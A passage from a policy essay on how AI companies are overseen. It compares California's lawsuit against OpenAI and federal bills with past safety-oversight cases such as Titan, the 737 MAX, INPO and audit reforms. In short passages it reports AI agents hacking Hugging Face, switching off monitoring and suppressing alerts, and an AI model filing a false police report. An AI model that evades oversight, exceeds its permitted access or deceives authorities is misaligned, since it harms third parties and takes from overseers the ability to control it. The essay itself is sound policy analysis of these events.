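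The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any profits it made from them and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, the penalty would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations.

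### Candour under threat of a lawsuit

The state's investigation has already revealed that OpenAI had publicly described only 27 of the 80 or more incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company may have considered the others too minor to mention, but outsiders cannot judge this without the details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

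OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

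He has a point about the incentives. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that published neither would have given prosecutors less to quote. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by waiving punishment for some voluntary safety reports. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public record, but it does not protect what a company voluntarily publishes on its website.

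Four non-profit groups have gone further and used companies' words in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court to stop the companies from continuing as they are.

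Unlike the attorney general, private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. They also cannot collect civil penalties. But California's courts have let private plaintiffs use this law to enforce other statutes that give them no right to sue. Nobody yet knows whether that would work for SB 53. If it did, outsiders would have a right to challenge companies that the legislature did not explicitly give them.

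To win a case against an AI company, plaintiffs need to show that particular practices were unlawful or unfair. A detailed promise about monitoring therefore helps them more than a chief executive's general fears about AI, which are easy to quote but much harder to use as the basis for a case.

### Trust, but verify

*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, is the fullest defence of California's approach. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published it in November 2026. The paper argues that because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people unprotected. It would let companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but require them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies would then check the companies'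 claims, and lawmakers would use what they learn to write better rules.

After finishing their work on the report, co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, joined OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works for the California office that receives companies' incident reports. Cuéllar had also helped lead the 2025 state report that first proposed "trust but verify", so he was partly assessing his own idea. The companies, the regulator and the regulator's advisers thus draw on the same small group of people, which is one of the ways regulatory capture begins, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

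Verification has been the weaker part of "trust but verify". The public knows about the Hugging Face break-in mainly from the victim, OpenAI, evaluators OpenAI invited in, and a lawsuit under older laws. Singer and his colleagues accept that California needs better ways of evaluating AI and fuller reports of serious incidents, and call SB 53 a first step.

Some critics think the law demands far too little, and OpenAI has partly agreed since the break-in. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require companies to monitor for serious incidents while they are still training and testing a model. Such a rule would have covered the July experiments and would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

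When a company can be fined for breaking its safety promises but not for making weak ones, its lawyers will advise it to promise less or to keep its wording vague, and more reporting would not change that. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has already shown that ambiguous wording can be useful to a company. A minimum standard set by the state would remove much of the incentive to make weak promises, but officials would then have to know what the standard should be, which is the problem that "trust but verify" was meant to avoid.

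Companies have objected that states require too much, or that too many governments impose requirements at once. In a letter about California's plans, OpenAI (2025) proposed that a developer should count as complying with state law if it signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would reduce duplicate paperwork, and a company that had satisfied one strict regulator could fairly ask others for an exemption. But the federal agreements are voluntary, so a state that accepted them would be replacing an enforceable duty with an unenforceable one.

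Others object to disclosure itself. Elon Musk's xAI sued over a different California law, which makes companies describe their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 is less exposed to this complaint because it lets companies redact trade secrets, but it could still face a free-speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social media company, X, against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they moderated certain kinds of content.

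### What the federal bills would add

Congress has not passed a law to back up the White House accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

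Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act differ in who bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to act against a model case by case. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts the burden on the company. Neither an approval requirement nor a ban on release would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved.

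The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to dealing with that problem. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine experiments as well as finished products. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, so victims could seek compensation without first persuading an attorney general to act. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

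## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The federal bills would change who can inspect an AI company, who can stop it and who pays for the harm it causes. The older cases also differed on these points, and on whether the maker had to answer its critics.

| Case | Who wrote the safety claim | Who could see the evidence | Who could object | Who had to answer | Who paid the checker | Result |
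|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan submersible | OceanGate | OceanGate | Anyone, informally | Nobody | No outside checker | Five deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing; the FAA in part | Boeing's delegates; the FAA | Boeing, to the FAA | Boeing | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Chemical companies | The public, for emissions | Anyone, informally | Nobody | No outside checker | Probably fewer accidents, no less pollution |
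| Responsible Care from 2005 | Chemical companies | Auditors, for management systems | Auditors | Companies, to auditors | Chemical companies | No measurable change |
| Gujarat, old audits | Auditors the plants hired | Plants and auditors | Auditors; the regulator | Plants, to the regulator | The plant | Widespread false passes |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | Auditors chosen by lottery | Auditors and backcheckers | Auditors; the regulator | Plants, to the regulator | A central pool | About 80 per cent fewer false passes, less pollution |
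| PIP breast implants | PIP | PIP; its certifier saw paperwork | The certifier; regulators | PIP, to both | PIP | Years of undetected fraud |
| INPO | Nuclear operators | INPO; the NRC | INPO and fellow operators | Chief executives, to their peers | Nuclear operators | Better operation, but a near miss at Davis-Besse |
| Core-cooling hearings | Reactor makers and the AEC | AEC staff, then the public | Citizens' groups; industry | Witnesses, under oath | The AEC | A slightly stricter rule |
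| NIST competitions | Cipher designers | Everyone | Everyone | Designers who wanted to win | Mostly the attackers' employers | SIKE and HAWK rejected before wide use |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The NSA and NIST | Everyone, except for the points' origin | Anyone | Nobody | No formal checker | Six years' delay after the warning |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR; the public in part | METR | Anthropic, by choice | METR's donors | Some corrected claims |
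| OpenAI under SB 53 | OpenAI | OpenAI; officials in part | Anyone, by complaint | OpenAI, if the state acts | No compulsory checker | No public ruling |
| White House accord | AI companies | Companies and their auditors | Auditors | Companies, to their own boards | AI companies | Too early to tell |

No single factor predicts the result. NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG for six years after the evidence against the generator became public. American reactors ran much better in 2010 than in the early 1980s, although the public cannot read INPO's reports. Boeing paid the people who approved the 737 MAX, just as nuclear operators pay INPO, but the results were very different.

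### Where the chain broke

Five steps lead from visible evidence to a repaired fault, and the cases failed at different steps. PIP's certifier and Gujarat's regulator failed at the first, because the certifier read paperwork and the regulator received invented measurements. Evidence of the Heartbleed bug and the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse was available, but nobody understood it in time. Boeing's delegates saw the danger in MCAS, but their questions stayed inside the company. Critics of Titan and Dual_EC_DRBG reached the people in charge, who were free to ignore them.

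Oversight can also fail in more than one way in the same case. Better reporting from Boeing's delegates might have prevented the first 737 MAX crash. But by December 2018 the FAA expected more crashes and let the aircraft fly anyway, so better reporting at that stage would not have prevented the second.

It is natural to repair whichever link failed last time. The gain may be small, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five links of some company's safety oversight hold with the probabilities in the first row:

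| | Evidence visible | Competent reader | Report reaches someone who can act | Maker must answer | Fault fixed | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Publish everything | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Enforce a duty to answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| Do both | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.27 |

Even with complete openness, 93 per cent of the faults would remain. If a link in the process holds with probability p, making it certain multiplies the overall chance that a fault is fixed by 1/p. Here, publication can at most double that chance, while a perfect duty to answer could multiply it by five.

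According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), the investigators recommended a new agreement with OSHA on handling whistleblowers' complaints and federal requirements that cover all submersibles on scientific or commercial dives. The agreement would help warnings get through, but Rush had already received several. Binding requirements would have made it harder for him to continue despite them.

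The calculation's weakest assumption is that the links are independent. Publication might embarrass a company into answering. If publication raised the fourth probability from 0.2 to 0.4 as well as making all the evidence visible, the overall chance would reach 0.13, the same as with the enforced duty. Much of the disagreement between people who want disclosure and people who want enforcement is therefore about how strongly makers react to publicity alone.

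### Drinking water reports

American water utilities provide some of the best evidence on that question. Since the late 1990s, they have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants in the water and any breaches of legal limits. Utilities with at least 10,000 customers have to mail it to every household.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Utilities that had to post their reports had averaged about one violation every two years, and they cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, also by Bennear and Olmstead, found that the more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent. Bennear and Olmstead suspected that utilities feared a political reaction, since customers cannot easily switch to another water company.

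A national study supports the effect but casts doubt on the explanation. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used records from more than 46,000 water systems between 1990 and 2001. They matched systems just large enough to fall under a disclosure rule with similar systems that were too small, and compared changes in their violations. Having to publish a report cut health violations by about 33 per cent, and the reduction lasted at least the four years they could observe. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the rule had begun in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, which suggests that violation trends in the two groups were not already diverging.

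In absolute terms, the reduction was 0.039 violations per system a year, or about one fewer violation per system every 25 years. Mailing the report to every home had no clear additional benefit. The response also varied little with customers' income, race or politics, whereas it might have varied more if angry customers had caused the improvement. Baker and colleagues now think utilities probably learned to run their systems better while preparing the reports, though they could not test this. Managers may also have acted out of fear of complaints, even if none came, and the data cannot distinguish this from learning.

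So disclosure may work even when hardly anyone reads it, which would count against the view that publicity needs a competent audience. But the water reports had an advantage over Responsible Care's pollution figures because they listed breaches of enforceable limits, so a manager who read one already knew what the law required.

Some of the reported improvement may not be real. Utilities can choose when and where to take samples, and earlier research in Massachusetts found them doing so to avoid violations. Federal auditors estimated that states reported only 76 per cent of health violations to the national database. Neither problem necessarily worsened when the reports began, but backchecks like those economists used in Gujarat would have made the result more convincing.

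### Evidence, and people who can read it

Among the cases in the table, checkers who examined the thing itself usually did better than those who examined documents about it. The chemical industry's auditors and PIP's certifier reviewed management systems. The colleges in Gujarat measured the plants' wastewater, and the cryptographers who broke SIKE ran their attack on its code. Access is not enough, though. INPO inspected every American nuclear site about every two years, yet acid still ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

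*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) explains why published facts often change nothing. A disclosure policy works when readers change what they do and the organisation then notices and changes too. Readers change only if the facts help them with something they care about, reach them when and where they make the decision, and are easy to understand. Los Angeles made restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the door. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. By contrast, workers in one study understood only about 60 per cent of the safety sheets for chemicals at their workplaces.

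Fung and colleagues closely examined eight American policies and rated three highly effective, three moderately effective (including the Toxics Release Inventory) and two ineffective. The ratings largely matched their theory's predictions, but the same researchers made both, using other people's studies.

Disclosure can work even if the general public doesn't read what is disclosed. Few borrowers study the figures that American banks must publish on mortgage lending by race and income, but advocacy groups have used them to negotiate with banks. The banks had a reason to listen because regulators consider their lending record before approving a merger. The advocacy groups' role is close to the one Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups, and it depends on both the groups' expertise and the regulators' power.

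Disclosure is also limited as a protection against catastrophes, because Fung and colleagues recommend it only where society can accept that some people will be better protected than others. Congress could have put warning labels on leaded petrol and let drivers choose, but it banned the fuel because lead damages children's brains no matter who buys it. Like those children, people who live near a reactor or are exposed to a dangerous AI model cannot protect themselves by reading a report and choosing another product.

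### Who can dismiss the checker

The experiment in "Auditors paid by the firms they inspect" provides the strongest evidence on payment because it used a lottery to decide which plants got independent auditors. But it changed auditor selection, pay and backchecks together, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. Nuclear operators have also paid INPO for decades without making it ineffective.

The cases differ in how much control the maker had over its checker. Gujarat's plants could hire another auditor, PIP could choose another certifier, and Boeing's managers influenced its delegates' pay and prospects. A nuclear operator, however, could not replace INPO with a more lenient inspectorate, and the designers in "Open attack on proposed standards in cryptography" had no say in who attacked their ciphers. Independence seems to depend less on who pays the checker than on whether the maker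 can get rid of a strict one.

By that standard, METR is only partly independent because Anthropic can decline to invite it back, and the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will be less independent than METR.

### Answers and penalties

The duty to answer and the power to punish are separate, and a few cases had one without much of the other. At the core-cooling hearings, witnesses had to answer questions from citizens' groups, even though the groups could not stop a reactor. The answers revealed doubts among the AEC's own experts and led to a modestly stricter rule, so a duty to answer has some value by itself.

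Regulators that don't have to explain how they use their power can also be slow to use it. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, and the NRC could have shut down Davis-Besse in 2001, but both hesitated while the manufacturer or owner stood to lose money. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons for not acting would make such hesitation easier to challenge.

Penalties also affect whether companies keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely to when they had a poor record of compliance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can help but cannot replace enforcement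 that deters violations.

They also found that promises worked better when companies made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Constant inspection may therefore be more useful than an occasional ultimatum. But companies that choose to make a promise differ from those that do not, so some of the pattern may reflect the companies rather than the regulator's methods.

### Two cases that fit badly

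INPO has a better record than most of the schemes in the table, even though it is controlled by the industry it inspects and lacks the public scrutiny that advocates of openness want. Its record can be reconciled with the conditions above because its inspectors see the reactors, understand them and cannot easily be replaced, chief executives answer to their peers, and the NRC can close a plant. On this reading, scrutiny has to be independent and powerful but need not be public.

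That explanation is rather convenient, because redefining who counts as an outsider could rescue almost any theory. But it does predict that confidential peer review should do worse where the regulator is weak. Fukushima is consistent with that, although one disaster in another country is weak evidence. It is also unclear how much of the American improvement INPO caused.

Responsible Care's accident record is harder to explain, because the code had no real penalties. But accidents were expensive for its members. Self-certification may work tolerably well when failures are frequent enough to learn from and the company pays for most of the damage. It is much less useful against a disaster that has never happened or that would cost more than the company is worth.

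Companies' fear that a rival's disgrace will hurt them too is a weaker substitute for public scrutiny than it seems. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after a major crisis in the chemical industry, an accident at one company did more harm to other companies than before. That harm shrank once the industry created a body to regulate itself. This helped careful companies but gave them less reason to worry about careless ones. The White House accord also relies on companies' fear of a shared disaster, and it could weaken that fear if it reassures the public before the companies are safer.

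### How little a clean record proves

Makers often point to the absence of accidents as evidence that their checks work. If the chance of a disaster in each trial is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

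*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used this rule, explained by the statistician James Hanley in 1983, to check surgeons' claims about keyhole operations. None of the published series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the number of operations in the series.

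Titan had survived 87 dives before its last. Dividing 3 by 87 gives an upper bound of 3.4 per cent on the risk of loss per dive, at 95 per cent confidence. But 49 of those dives used an earlier hull that was scrapped. For the remaining 38, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 7.6 per cent, or about one dive in 13.

Even this is too generous, because the formula applies only when every trial carries the same risk, and Titan's risk was rising. According to federal investigators quoted in Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage*, layers of the submersible's carbon fibre probably came apart at the end of dive 80, and the damage grew until dive 88. The seven dives in between succeeded, but seven successes are compatible with a risk of up to 35 per cent on each dive.

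For technologies with stricter targets, it can take more than a century to show from experience alone that the target is met. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an aircraft system causes fewer than one catastrophe per billion flight hours, one needs about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. If American airlines made ten million two-hour flights a year, all in aircraft with that system, they would need 150 years to accumulate those hours. Similarly, no American reactor melted down in the 31 years from Three Mile Island to 2010, but by the same rule that record is compatible with a rate as high as one meltdown in the country roughly every ten years.

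The bound is not an estimate of the risk, and a short record does not make something dangerous. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that relying on such bounds out of caution can backfire. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what people already know and updates it with the record. When people try to start from ignorance, the answer depends on how they express that ignorance. For Titan's 38 dives, two standard ways give a risk of 2.5 per cent and 1.3 per cent on the next dive.

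Knowledge about the material would have mattered more than either figure. An engineer who knew that the hull weakened with use, or who had seen the strain readings after dive 80, would have had good reason to estimate a much higher risk. A company that shows outsiders only its clean record withholds the information they most need to interpret that record.

Experience gives AI companies even less reason for reassurance. If frontier models were all alike, thirty without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a risk of nearly 10 per cent per model. But each new model is more capable than the last, so the earlier ones are weaker evidence of its safety than the formula assumes.

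### What openness costs

The risk that public scrutiny will help attackers or rivals depends on whether outsiders can check a claim without learning how to cause harm. They can check a cipher this way, but not a map of how far a chlorine cloud would spread. AI companies' evidence contains both kinds of material, so they will always have some grounds for redaction.

Redactions are easier to trust when someone outside the company can compare the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did at Anthropic. They are easier still to trust when that person also has a say in what to remove, which METR did not have.

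Public scrutiny can also do subtler harm by making people write defensively. Fung and colleagues describe how the American Institute of Medicine, which estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, proposed that hospitals publicly report mistakes that killed or seriously injured patients. Doctors' groups replied that public reports would drive physicians to hide their mistakes to avoid being sued, and the proposal failed. The doctors had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it could still be right.

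Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff record 90 per cent of the faults they notice while their reports are private, and outsiders learn of a third of those, or 30 per cent of the faults. If publishing the reports makes staff record only 60 per cent, outsiders know of twice as many faults, but the company's managers lose a third of their information. Managers are usually the first who could fix a fault, so the public could end up less safe even though it is better informed.

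The answer is to publish information such as emissions, test results and plant grades, which do not identify the employee who spoke up, and to keep what people confess in private confidential. Interviews and early drafts often do identify that employee, but an inspector can read them without releasing them. People can still distort published results by being selective, for example when surgeons avoid the sickest patients to protect their figures, so the measurements need checking too.

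Companies complain most about delay, and they can usually estimate what it costs them. Nobody can do the same for an accident that did not happen. The 737 MAX was certified and later grounded for 20 months. A ten-month review before certification would have been worth the delay if it had found the flaw in MCAS, but not if it had only repeated the work of Boeing's delegates.

Deadlines can limit the delay, but they also give a company a reason to release its evidence slowly. The time allowed for objections should therefore start when outsiders receive the evidence rather than when the company announces its plans.
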